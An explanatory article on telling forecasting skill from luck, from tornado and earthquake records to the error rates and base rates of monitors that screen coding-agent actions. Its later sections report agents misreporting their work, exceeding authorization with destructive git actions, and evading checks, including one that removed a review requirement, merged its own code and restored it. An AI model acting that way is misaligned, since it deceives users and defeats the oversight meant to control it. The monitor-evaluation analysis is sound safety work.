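# Telling skill from luck in short, self-selected prediction records, and the sample sizes needed to show that an AI monitor works

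## What is a track record of yes-or-no predictions, and what counts as skill?

A track record is a list of past predictions set beside what happened. If every prediction states only that some event will or will not occur, each entry is right or wrong, and the record can be reduced to a count such as "nine out of ten". People who forecast weather, elections or share prices advertise themselves with such counts. The makers of AI monitors, programs that decide whether an action is too risky for an AI agent to carry out, in effect do the same. But very different histories can produce the same count. Statisticians and meteorologists have developed most of the tools for telling these histories apart, and the tools apply to monitors with little change.

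Take an invented case. A forecaster publishes ten yes-or-no predictions, and nine come true. At least five explanations fit:

- The forecaster has skill, some knowledge or method that will go on working.
- The forecaster was guessing and got lucky.
- The questions were easy, so that anyone giving the obvious answer would have done about as well. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is nearly always right.
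- The forecaster made more than ten predictions and left failures off the list.
- The forecaster tried many indicators against past events, kept the one that scored best, and now presents its score.

The explanations can also combine. A forecaster with a little skill may also have been lucky, and may have quietly left two wrong predictions out of the record.

### From a count to a table

A count doesn't show which kinds of success and failure went into it. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists under the World Meteorological Organization, illustrates this with a made-up year of daily rain forecasts. Each day falls into one of four categories, depending on whether rain was forecast and whether it fell.

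| | Rain fell | No rain fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast: rain | 82 (hits) | 38 (false alarms) | 120 |
| Forecast: no rain | 23 (misses) | 222 (correct negatives) | 245 |
| Total | 105 | 260 | 365 |

The 105 rainy days are the positives and the 260 dry days are the negatives, whatever the forecast was. Each rate below is one cell, or the sum of two cells, divided by a total, and most confusion about the rates is about which total to divide by.

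The rainy column gives recall and the miss rate, which always add up to 100%. The forecaster caught 82 of the 105 rainy days, a recall of 78%, and missed the other 23, a miss rate of 22%. The dry column gives the false-alarm rate. The forecaster predicted rain on 38 of the 260 dry days, or 15%. The top row gives precision. The forecaster predicted rain on 120 days and 82 of them were wet, so precision is 68%. Accuracy is the sum of the two correct cells divided by the total number of days, (82 + 222) / 365, or 83%.

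The same 38 mistakes make up 15% of the dry days but 32% of the rain forecasts. Meteorologists call the 32% figure the false alarm *ratio*, which equals one minus precision. The term is easy to confuse with "false-alarm rate".

A score of nine out of ten is an accuracy of 90% if the ten predictions were a mixture of yes and no. If all ten were "yes", it is a precision of 90%, and the record contains nothing about recall, because nobody has counted the events that the forecaster failed to predict. A record can just as easily show recall and leave out precision. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (Aitken, Tippett and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical group whose model predicted the start of each of the last three large floods to within a day, which is a recall of 100%. An agency invests in the forecasts and prepares for the next predicted flood, which never comes.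 The model had predicted "10 of the last 3" floods. If three of those ten warnings were right, precision was 30%. The phrase adapts a joke by the economist Paul Samuelson, who wrote that Wall Street indexes had predicted nine of the last five recessions.

### What skill means

The forecaster in the table was right 83% of the time, but someone who predicted "no rain" every day that year would have been right on 260 of 365 days, or 71%, without knowing any meteorology. For this reason, the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group defines skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast, or baseline. The baseline is generally an unskilled forecast, such as random chance, "the same as last time", or the historical average. The forecaster's accuracy is 12 percentage points higher than that of the always-dry baseline.

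An advantage on past cases may not carry over to new ones, so Aitken and colleagues also want to see it on data that played no part in building or choosing the model. In one of their examples, a group trains a model of extreme rain on data from 2000 to 2020 and tests it on data from 2021 to 2025, but also uses the test scores to choose the model's features. The model then does much worse in real use than it did in the test. Skill therefore means performance above the baseline that would persist on new cases.

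Skill of this kind seems to exist among human forecasters. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared people's accuracy from one season to the next in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The correlation averaged .70, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Diligence may explain some of that correlation, since the score multiplies a person's accuracy by the share of questions they answered, and people who answer many questions one year probably do so again. According to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, the tournament's top performers, called *superforecasters*, stayed highly accurate across hundreds of questions and for two years in a row did not show regression toward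 the mean, the slide back to average that one expects of people whose high scores were luck. The organizers had put them into elite teams, though, which may have helped.

In the same data, past accuracy predicted accuracy over a whole season well, but it correlated only .13 with the accuracy of a single forecast. Outcomes are noisy, and skill becomes visible only when the noise averages out over many questions.

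*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives a sense of how many predictions are needed to tell skill from luck in contests where people state probabilities. These contests use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Suppose two forecasters answer 100 questions and their probabilities typically differ by about 0.1. Equal ability begins to look implausible only when their average scores differ by more than 0.02. Winners often lead by less, and the paper concludes that the winners in its own examples were probably lucky.

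### P-value, confidence interval and power

A p-value is the probability that a predictor with no skill would produce a record at least this good. For the invented forecaster, it is the probability that an unskilled person would get nine or ten right out of ten. A low p-value means that such a record would be surprising from someone without skill, but it doesn't show that this forecaster is probably skilled, because the calculation assumes no skill and doesn't account for how common skilled forecasters are.

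*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) points out that a p-value tests every assumption behind its calculation at once, including the assumption that nobody selected the result for presentation because it looked good. Forecasters who publish their own records but hide the failures can therefore obtain a tiny p-value with no skill, because that assumption is false even though the arithmetic is correct.

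A confidence interval is a range of values for the true rate, such as the share of predictions a forecaster would get right in the long run. If its assumptions hold, the procedure for computing a 95% interval produces a range that contains the true rate in 95% of repetitions, though any single interval either contains it or does not. Short records give wide intervals, so nine correct predictions out of ten are compatible with a long-run rate well below 90%.

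The power of a test is the probability, before any data are collected, that it will detect skill of a given size if that skill exists. The size must be stated because a test may have high power to detect a near-perfect forecaster and very little to detect one who is slightly better than the baseline. When power is low, failing to find skill is weak evidence that there is none.

Experts misunderstand these definitions too. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, who ranged from students to statisticians and teachers of methodology. It found misreadings in all the groups, and a common one was treating the p-value as the probability that a hypothesis is true.

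### A monitor as a predictor

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that can take actions such as running commands, editing files and sending requests over a network. A monitor labels each action as risky or acceptable, and each label is one yes-or-no prediction. The rain table can be reused with "risky" and "harmless" as the column headings and "flagged" and "not flagged" as the row headings. Recall is then the share of risky actions that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags.

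A rain forecast can be checked against the weather, but an action that a monitor blocks never runs, so a person or another program has to decide whether it would have been harmful. Any mistakes in those decisions affect every rate calculated from them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a monitor that approves or denies actions that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, tries to take outside a restricted environment. The monitor approved 99.1% of a sample of actions that users had already approved. It denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, which is its recall on those cases. The approval figure is reassuring only to the extent that the users' own approvals were sound, and the paper lists users approving commands without fully understanding them among the reasons for building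 the monitor.

### Anthropic's evaluation of March 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In its original default setting, it asks the user before running a command or modifying a file, and users accept 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes an alternative, auto mode, in which a monitor takes over the approvals, and gives the monitor's error rates. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that new sessions on several subscription plans would start in auto mode. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in it, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

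The monitor checks shell commands, web requests and most other actions that could do damage. The agent can read files, and edit files inside the user's project, without a check. In March the monitor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose, so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to approve an action, and the outputs of the agent's tools, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker.

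The action is then judged in two stages. Stage 1 is a fast filter that answers yes (block) or no (allow) without reasoning, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it answers no, the action runs. Otherwise, stage 2 reads the same input, reasons step by step, and makes the final decision.

Anthropic tested this on three datasets. The first contains 10,000 real Claude Code actions from Anthropic employees' work. The second contains 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorized, such as by deleting remote branches of a code repository after a vague request to clean up. Anthropic took these from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The third contains 1,000 synthetic attempts at data exfiltration, which means sending private data where it should not go.

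| | False-alarm rate, real traffic (10,000) | Miss rate, real overeager actions (52) | Miss rate, synthetic exfiltration (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full pipeline | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second row describes the monitor that users encounter, with both stages running. Stage 2 receives only the actions that stage 1 has flagged, so it can release some of them but can't catch anything stage 1 missed. Adding it therefore can't increase false alarms or reduce misses. The table implies that stage 2 released about 95% of the harmless actions that stage 1 had flagged, along with roughly 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the exfiltration attempts that stage 1 had correctly caught.

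The monitor missed nine of the 52 actions (17%), and with so few actions, that rate is quite uncertain. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), the monitor treated this as permission to forcibly overwrite the repository's history.

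Stage 1's 6.6% in the table does not correspond to any whole number of actions out of 52, since three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%. It could be an average over repeated runs, but Anthropic does not say. Anthropic also does not explain how it determined which of the 10,000 real actions were harmless. If it counted all of them as harmless, the 0.4% amounts to 40 blocked actions, and any justified block among them would have been counted as a false alarm. Anthropic also tuned stage 1 on the overeager set, so those 52 actions were not entirely new to the monitor.

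Whether a 17% miss rate shows skill depends on the baseline. Anthropic says that auto mode is a substantial improvement on running the agent with no checks, and arguably a step back from careful manual approval. In an experiment Anthropic reported in August, however, 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among their approval requests, and only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. A later version of the monitor blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

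The March figures aren't enough to calculate the monitor's precision, the share of its blocks that are justified, because the risky and harmless actions came from separate collections and nobody has stated how common risky actions are in ordinary use. Precision depends heavily on that frequency. If one action in a thousand is risky and the rates for real actions hold, then among 10,000 actions the monitor would stop about eight of the ten risky ones and 40 harmless ones, so about one block in six would be justified. If one action in a hundred is risky, about two blocks in three would be justified.

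## How well would someone with no skill have done?

The best-known lesson about baselines comes from tornado forecasts. In the spring of 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast twice a day whether conditions in each of 18 districts east of the Rocky Mountains favored tornadoes. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996), a history of the episode, pools the results from March to May.

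| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast: tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast: no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley published the percentage of forecasts that came true, which works out to 96.6% overall. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied that someone who forecast "no tornado" every time, without studying any weather records, would have scored 98.2% (2,752 / 2,803).

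Accuracy is a poor measure here because quiet occasions outnumber tornadoes by more than fifty to one, so the 2,680 correct "no tornado" calls largely determine the score. Accuracy can even rise when a forecaster gets worse. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, imagines Finley tossing a coin before each tornado warning and withdrawing the warning on tails. About half of the hits disappear, but so do about half of the more numerous false alarms, so accuracy rises to 97.4% on Stephenson's numbers.

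### Taking chance out of the score

Gilbert's first remedy was to ignore the correct "no tornado" calls. Here *a* is the number of hits, *b* the number of false alarms, *c* the number of misses, *d* the number of correct negatives and *n* the total. He divided the hits by all the occasions on which Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred, *a* / (*a* + *b* + *c*), which gives 28 / 123, or 0.23. Meteorologists still use this ratio and call it the "threat score" or "critical success index".

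Gilbert saw that lucky hits inflate the ratio, especially when the event is common. If Finley had issued 100 warnings at random across the 2,803 occasions, about 1.8 of them (100 × 51 / 2,803) would have coincided with a tornado. Subtracting this number, *e*, from the top and bottom of the ratio lowers it slightly, to 0.22.

The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a different score in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*, also from 1884. He imagined that an infallible forecaster makes a fraction *i* of the predictions and that someone guessing at random makes the rest, saying "tornado" with probability *q*. When a tornado is coming, the pair forecast it with probability *i* + (1 − *i*)*q*, which is their recall. When none is coming, only the guesser says "tornado", so their false-alarm rate is (1 − *i*)*q*. Peirce's score is recall minus the false-alarm rate, which equals *i*.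 For Finley it is 54.9% − 2.6%, or 0.52.

The Heidke skill score dates from 1926, although Murphy found the same formula in an 1888 paper by the mathematician M. H. Doolittle. It corrects accuracy for chance. Someone who issued 100 warnings at random would make about 2,656 correct calls (*E*), counting both warnings and non-warnings. Finley made 2,708, about 52 more, and a perfect forecaster would make about 147 more. Finley's score is the ratio of those two improvements, which is 0.36 before rounding either one.

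The last column of the next table shows how each score would change if Finley had issued 72 more false alarms, with everything else the same.

| Score | Formula | Finley | Always "no tornado" | Finley with 144 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (*a* + *d*) / *n* | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Gilbert, uncorrected | *a* / (*a* + *b* + *c*) | 0.23 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Gilbert, corrected | (*a* − *e*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* − *e*) | 0.22 | 0 | 0.13 |
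| Peirce | *a* / (*a* + *c*) − *b* / (*b* + *d*) | 0.52 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Heidke | (*a* + *d* − *E*) / (*n* − *E*) | 0.36 | 0 | 0.23 |

The three chance-corrected scores differ because they divide the same surplus by different amounts. Finley had 28 hits and would have had 1.8 by chance, a surplus of 26.2. Peirce's score divides that surplus by 50.1, the surplus a perfect forecaster would have had. Heidke's divides it by 73.7 and Gilbert's by 121.2. Gilbert's divisor is the surplus plus every false alarm and miss, while Heidke's is the surplus plus half of them. In Peirce's score, false alarms count only as a share of the 2,752 occasions without a tornado, so doubling them barely changes the score. When events are rare, Peirce's score is close to plain recall, as CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research center, points out.

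The best score depends on how much harm each kind of error does. CAWCR notes that missing fog at an airport can be so damaging that forecasters are right to warn too often, and a score close to recall suits them. If people have to act on every warning, Gilbert's or Heidke's score reflects the burden better. Doolittle had no faith in the 1888 formula, and wrote that correcting percentages that mix easy and hard predictions "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". The German meteorologist Wladimir Köppen also doubted that any single number could express what a forecast is worth. He wanted weather services to assess their forecasts with detailed tables and give the public a plain statement with concrete examples. A full table is especially useful for monitors, because anyone with the four counts can compute whichever score they need.

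Stephenson concludes that Finley did have skill. The odds of a tornado warning were 28 to 23 when a tornado followed and 72 to 2,680 when none did. The first odds divided by the second give an *odds ratio* of 45, which would be about 1 without skill. The natural logarithm of 45 is 3.81, with a standard error of 0.31, so the result is about twelve standard errors from zero. The calculation favours Finley by treating all 2,803 forecasts as independent, when one storm system can produce tornadoes in several districts on the same day. Even so, a gap that wide is very hard to attribute to luck. A forecaster can have a great deal of skill and still be wrong in most of their warnings, and 72 of Finley's 100 were false alarms. CAWCR therefore can't be right to describe the odds ratio as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit and not a false alarm.

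All of these scores also depend on an agreed definition of a hit. The meteorologist Hazen, in *Verification of Tornado Predictions* (1887), complained that a tornado five miles outside the district named in a warning counted twice against Finley, once as a false alarm and once as a miss. When Hazen rescored Finley's forecasts for June 1885 with partial credit for near misses, the score rose from 15% under Gilbert's uncorrected method to 49%. The complaint is fair, but the 49% is somewhat suspect because Hazen chose how much credit to give after seeing the forecasts and outcomes.

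### Choosing a baseline

"No skill" can mean several things. Finley's forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. Someone who issued the same number of warnings at random would have been right 94.7% of the time, but someone who never issued a warning would have been right more often than Finley. How impressive a record is depends on the strongest simple alternative it beats, and there are five common ones.

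**A coin flip** would get about five out of ten yes-or-no predictions right. It is a fair baseline only if both answers were about equally likely and nobody could easily tell which was coming. Forecasters who advertise nine out of ten usually invite this comparison because it makes them look most skilled.

**The base rate** is usually harder to beat. Suppose the invented forecaster's ten questions all asked "will this government still be in office next month?", and that governments survive a given month 98% of the time. Someone who always answers yes should expect 9.8 correct out of ten, so a score of nine would be slightly worse than that. Murphy points out that taking the base rate from the test period understates skill, because it gives forecasters no credit for foreseeing that the period would be unusual. Taking it from earlier years avoids this. The base rate also depends on which occasions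 are counted. Hazen argued that the relevant chance for judging tornado forecasts was that of a tornado on the fifty or so days a year when tornadoes were likely, not on any day of the year.

**Persistence** is the prediction that things will stay as they are. *Testing earthquake predictions* (Luen and Stark, 2008) gives the example of forecasting rain tomorrow if it rains today and dry weather otherwise. This works quite well, and a meteorologist who can't beat it adds little.

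**A market price** is available for many elections, sports matches and shares, and it already reflects much of what the public knows. Suppose a forecaster buys ten contracts at 90 cents each, and each pays a dollar if a different event happens. Nine of the events happen. The forecaster was right nine times out of ten but spent nine dollars and received nine dollars, so the predictions added nothing to what the market had already priced in.

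**A simple alarm rule** is the natural baseline for a warning system. For an AI monitor, it could be a short list of forbidden patterns, such as commands that delete files in bulk or overwrite shared history. Comparing a monitor's accuracy with that of "allow everything" is useless, for Gilbert's reason: if one action in a thousand is risky, allowing everything is right 99.9% of the time. On Peirce's score, it gets zero, as does a monitor that blocks everything or blocks at random. In Anthropic's March figures, the monitor in Claude Code had 83% recall and 0.4% false alarms, which gives it a score of 0.83. That is well above zero, but a list of patterns would also score above zero, and only a test of both on the same actions could show how much the language model adds.

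Any baseline should use only information that was available when the predictions were made, and the evaluator should choose it before seeing the results. Otherwise the evaluator could easily pick a baseline that happened to do badly.

### When one event makes another more likely

A careless baseline can mislead even experts, as earthquake prediction shows. Earthquakes come in clusters, since large ones almost always have aftershocks and some have foreshocks. If a tester assumes that earthquakes strike at random times, someone with no skill can appear skilled by predicting another one soon after each earthquake.

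Luen and Stark deliberately exploited this with a simple rule. After every earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more anywhere in the world, the rule predicts another at least as large within 21 days and 50 kilometers. They applied it to a global catalog of 2,013 such earthquakes from 2000 to 2004. To keep ordinary aftershocks from counting as successes, they accepted a predicted earthquake only if no larger one had struck nearby in the preceding 21 days, and the rule still correctly predicted 85 earthquakes.

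They then ran a standard significance test. They held the predictions fixed, shuffled the dates of the earthquakes among the recorded places and magnitudes, and counted successes again. The highest count in 1,000 shuffles was 48, so the p-value was below 0.001. By that test, the rule predicts earthquakes far better than chance, even though it uses no geophysical insight and misses about 96% of them.

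Luen and Stark say the test is at fault. Shuffling the earthquakes destroys their clustering, so the test's version of chance leaves out the fact that earthquakes set off other earthquakes. The test also keeps the predictions fixed, though the rule would have issued different predictions if the earthquakes had been different. Luen and Stark recommend keeping the real earthquake record and comparing a forecaster's success with that of a simple rule such as theirs.

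This point had already been central to a dispute in Greece. Starting in the 1980s, Varotsos, Alexopoulos and Nomicos, known together as VAN, issued earthquake predictions based on electrical signals in the ground. Published tests of the predictions gave opposite results. According to Luen and Stark, the two sides disagreed even on how many earthquakes VAN had predicted.

Kagan (1996), in *VAN earthquake predictions*, examined 28 predictions from 1987 to 1989 and found seven earthquakes that matched them under VAN's own updated rules. Random timing would have produced about 3.3 matches on average, and seven or more only 3.6% of the time. VAN had adjusted the rules after seeing the data, which weakens this modest evidence for VAN. The 3.6% also depended on the aftershock definition and the earthquake catalog. When Kagan removed aftershocks and foreshocks, it became 3.3% under one definition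 of an aftershock and 35% under another. With a different catalog it was around 10%.

Then Kagan tried raising an alarm after every earthquake of magnitude 5 or more, without using any electrical measurements. This rule also scored seven successes, and the same shuffling test put the probability of doing so well by chance at 0.4%, lower than for VAN's result. The comparison is imperfect, because Kagan tuned two of the rule's settings until it reached seven, and it raised 46 alarms to VAN's 28. Kagan also allowed that a weak link between the signals and earthquakes might be real. But VAN's seven successes can't establish that link if a rule that ignores the signals can match them.

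Mulargia and Gasperini (1992), in *Evaluating the statistical validity beyond chance of 'VAN' earthquake precursors*, attributed VAN's successes to chance, but found that large earthquakes were *followed* by VAN predictions for the same place and magnitude more often than chance would allow. This is what we would expect if earthquakes were prompting the predictions. It doesn't prove that they were, since an electrical disturbance after an earthquake could produce the same pattern.

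Clustering probably matters for AI agents too, because an agent that has just tried to get around one restriction may well try again in the same session. A monitor that simply flagged everything for a while after the first alarm could then appear skilled, so a fair baseline should use the same rule.

### Why precision collapses when risky actions are rare

Even a monitor that easily beats every baseline can raise mostly false alarms if risky actions are rare enough. Out of *N* actions, the number of risky ones that the monitor flags is *N* × base rate × recall. The number of harmless ones it flags is *N* × (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and *N* cancels:

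precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

This is Bayes' theorem applied to alarms. The next table extends the earlier example of Claude Code's monitor (83% recall, 0.4% false-alarm rate) to 100,000 actions and adds a third, lower base rate.

| Risky actions | Risky actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 68% |
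| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 400 | 2% |

The monitor is the same in all three rows. Risky actions become rarer from row to row, but the number of false alarms barely changes because nearly all actions are harmless in every row. Half of the alarms are justified when about one action in 209 is risky.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), worked this out for software that detects break-ins on computer networks. In the example, a small installation produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 are intrusive. Even a detector that flagged every intrusive record would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be genuine. Lowering the detection rate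 from 100% to 70% makes much less difference. At the stricter false-alarm rate, it reduces the share of genuine alarms from two-thirds to 58%.

The same asymmetry holds for the monitor in Claude Code. If one action in a thousand is risky, catching every risky action would raise precision from 17% to 20%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise precision to 29%.

Axelsson worried mainly about the person reading the alarms. Studies of power stations and factories suggested that operators lose faith in a warning device and start to ignore it when half of its alarms are false. Low precision is less dangerous in a monitor that blocks actions automatically, because it doesn't rely on a person to respond. False alarms still interrupt work, though, and if a user has to approve each blocked action, Axelsson's concern fully applies to that user.

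### How often do coding agents take risky actions?

Everything in that table depends on a base rate that few people have measured. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, built *MALT* (2025), a collection of 10,919 labeled agent transcripts, in response to the lack of public data on such incidents. The collection is useful for testing whether monitors recognize bad behavior, but not for estimating a base rate, because it includes behavior that researchers deliberately prompted.

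A 2026 study came closer by examining 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Some came from the researchers' own work and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of sessions by open-source developers. The researchers looked for two behaviors. *Overselling* means describing the work to the user more favorably than the evidence supports, such as reporting that tests passed when nobody had run them. *Monitor evasion* means weakening a check on the agent's work without permission. In one case, an agent removed the human review requirement, merged its own code and then restored the requirement.

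The researchers used a language model, Claude Opus 5, to grade each transcript against a detailed written rubric. A case counted as severe if the behavior was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live. The researchers revised the rubrics after checking severe cases by hand in 100 random sessions and comparing the model's verdicts with a small hand-labeled set. They then used a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to generate arguments against every severe verdict, and reviewed the disagreements. They found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%.

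Those labels may contain many mistakes, because the judge is itself a detector of rare events and the arithmetic of the previous table applies to it. If 1% of sessions were truly severe, and the judge found all of them but also wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would report about 2%, and about half of the sessions it flagged would be mistakes. The second model was meant to remove such mistakes, but the researchers gave no error rates for the finished procedure. The judge also had to treat unclear cases as not severe, and misconduct by omission was hard to spot, both of which lower the count.

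One user also accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules for the agent to break. Many other sessions contained no check that an agent could have evaded. Some users may have been happy for the agent to skip a check, which isn't always clear from a transcript. So 2% is a reasonable order of magnitude for developers like these, but a poor guide to any particular company or user.

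It is also a rate per session, whereas a monitor checks single actions. SWE-chat contains 355,000 tool calls in 6,000 sessions, or about 59 per session. If each session with severe evasion contained exactly one bad action, about one action in 3,100 would be bad, and a monitor with Anthropic's March error rates would have a precision of about 6%. That figure could easily be several times too high or too low. Claude Code's monitor doesn't check file reads, and if half of all calls are file reads, the base rate among the rest doubles and precision rises to about 12%. Precision would be higher still if some sessions contained several bad actions, or if we counted milder ones that a monitor ought to stop. But the actions a user most wants blocked, such as deleting somebody's files rather than skipping a code review, may be much rarer than one in 3,100.

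## Could luck explain a short record?

Suppose the invented forecaster's ten questions were independent, and someone with no skill had an even chance on each. Ten answers can be right or wrong in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely ways. One of these is a perfect record and ten contain a single mistake, so an unskilled person gets nine or more right with probability 11/1,024, or about 0.011.

This is the exact binomial test, and it works for any baseline *b*. Each sequence with *k* right answers out of *n* has probability *b*ᵏ(1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The tester multiplies this by the number of such sequences, does the same for every better score, and adds the results. If the obvious answers would have been right 80% of the time, the probability of getting exactly nine right out of ten is 10 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2 = 0.27, and that of getting all ten right is 0.8¹⁰ = 0.11. The p-value is then about 0.38, so someone giving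 the obvious answers would have more than a one-in-three chance of doing at least as well as the forecaster. The record is significant at the customary 0.05 level only if the baseline is about 60% or lower.

### From a p-value to the chance of skill

Since the calculation assumes no skill, 0.011 is not the chance that the forecaster was merely lucky. Getting from it to the probability of skill takes two more numbers, namely how often a skilled forecaster would produce such a record and how common skilled forecasters are. Bayes' rule combines them:

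odds of skill after the record = odds before × (probability of the record with skill / probability without)

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. A skilled forecaster who gets 80% of these even-chance questions right on average has a 0.268 probability of scoring exactly nine out of ten, compared with 0.0098 for an unskilled one, so the ratio is about 27.

| Share of forecasters who have skill | Chance that this one has skill, after nine out of ten |
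|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 96% |
| 1 in 10 | 75% |
| 1 in 100 | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.7% |

The p-value is 0.011 in every row. In the third row, a group of 1,000 forecasters would include ten skilled ones and 990 unskilled ones. About three of the skilled forecasters and about ten of the unskilled ones would score nine.

The answer also depends on how accurate a skilled forecaster is assumed to be. If skill means being right 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio falls to about 4, and the 75% in the second row becomes 31%. Nobody knows these inputs precisely for pundits or stock pickers, but anyone who concludes from nine out of ten that a forecaster has skill is assuming values for them, and it helps to write those values down.

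### How good might the forecaster be?

A p-value doesn't measure the size of the skill either. For that we need an interval, and there are several ways to compute one.

The textbook method treats the observed share *s* as if it came from a bell curve. Its interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of *s*, where the standard error is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*) and *n* is the number of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended standard errors of this kind for tests of language models, at a time when most developers published scores without error bars. The method relies on the central limit theorem, which, as Miller noted, justifies the bell curve only when *n* is large.

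Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, objected that many newer tests have only tens of questions, too few for the textbook confidence interval to be reliable. For nine correct answers out of ten, the 95% interval runs from 71% to 109%, though accuracy cannot exceed 100%. For ten out of ten, the standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point and implies certainty. Both faults appeared on a real 20-question test of tool use.

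Two older methods avoid them. The **Clopper–Pearson interval** contains every true rate that the exact binomial test would not reject. For nine out of ten, its lower limit is 55.5%, because someone who is right 55.5% of the time scores nine or more in 2.5% of attempts. Its upper limit is 99.7%, because someone who is right 99.7% of the time scores nine or fewer in 2.5% of attempts. The **Wilson interval** keeps the bell curve but computes the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed share. A candidate rate θ belongs in the interval if it lies within 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/*n*) of the observed share, and solving for θ gives the two limits.

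| Record | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 correct | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% | 55.5% to 99.7% |
| 10 of 10 correct | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% | 69% to 100% |
| 9 of 52 missed | 7% to 28% | 9% to 30% | 8% to 30% |

The methods should be judged by how often their intervals contain the true rate. For a forecaster who is right 90% of the time, we can calculate this by checking every possible score on ten questions. The textbook interval contains 90% in only 65% of these records, mostly because 35% of them are perfect and get an interval of zero width. Wilson's interval contains it in 93% and Clopper–Pearson's in 99%. Bowyer and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with known accuracies. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time.

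They recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian *credible interval* over Clopper–Pearson, which is usually wider than necessary. A 95% credible interval contains the true rate with 95% probability, given the prior. If every accuracy from 0% to 100% was equally plausible beforehand, the interval for nine correct predictions out of ten is 59% to 98%. Clopper–Pearson has one advantage for safety claims, which is that if the cases are independent, its 95% interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is.

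A record of nine correct predictions out of ten is consistent with a forecaster who is right 60% of the time and with one who is right 97% of the time, by every method here except the textbook one.

The last row of the table covers the monitor in Claude Code, which missed nine of 52 real overeager actions. The exact interval for its miss rate is 8% to 30%, so its recall could be anywhere from 70% to 92%. Several of the 52 actions may have come from the same session or the same kind of task, which would make the uncertainty larger. Nobody outside Anthropic can compute an exact interval for the fast first stage alone, because the published miss rate of 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of misses out of 52. Three misses would give an interval of about 1% to 16%, and four would give about 2% to 19%.

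### Twenty forecasts from political television

Metaxas and Leigh (2013), in *The Predictive Power of Political Pundits*, searched transcripts of two Australian political programs, *Insiders* and *Meet the Press*, for every prediction that events could prove wrong. The transcripts covered the three months before the 2007 and 2010 elections. In 32 hours of television, they found 20 such predictions, 13 of which had come true. The rest of the talk was too hedged to score. For example, one panelist advised viewers to watch a particular parliamentary seat. The candidate there lost but did better than the party did across the state, and Metaxas and Leigh could not say whether the panelist had been right.

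Coin flips would get 13 or more of 20 predictions right about 13% of the time, so luck could plausibly explain the pundits' record. The record is also consistent with skill, because the exact 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from 41% to 85%.

The forecasts varied in difficulty, so a coin flip isn't quite the right baseline. One panelist named the exact date of the 2010 election when there were at least a dozen possible dates. Metaxas and Leigh rated some of the other correct forecasts as easy, such as the one that an election would come before parliament's next sitting.

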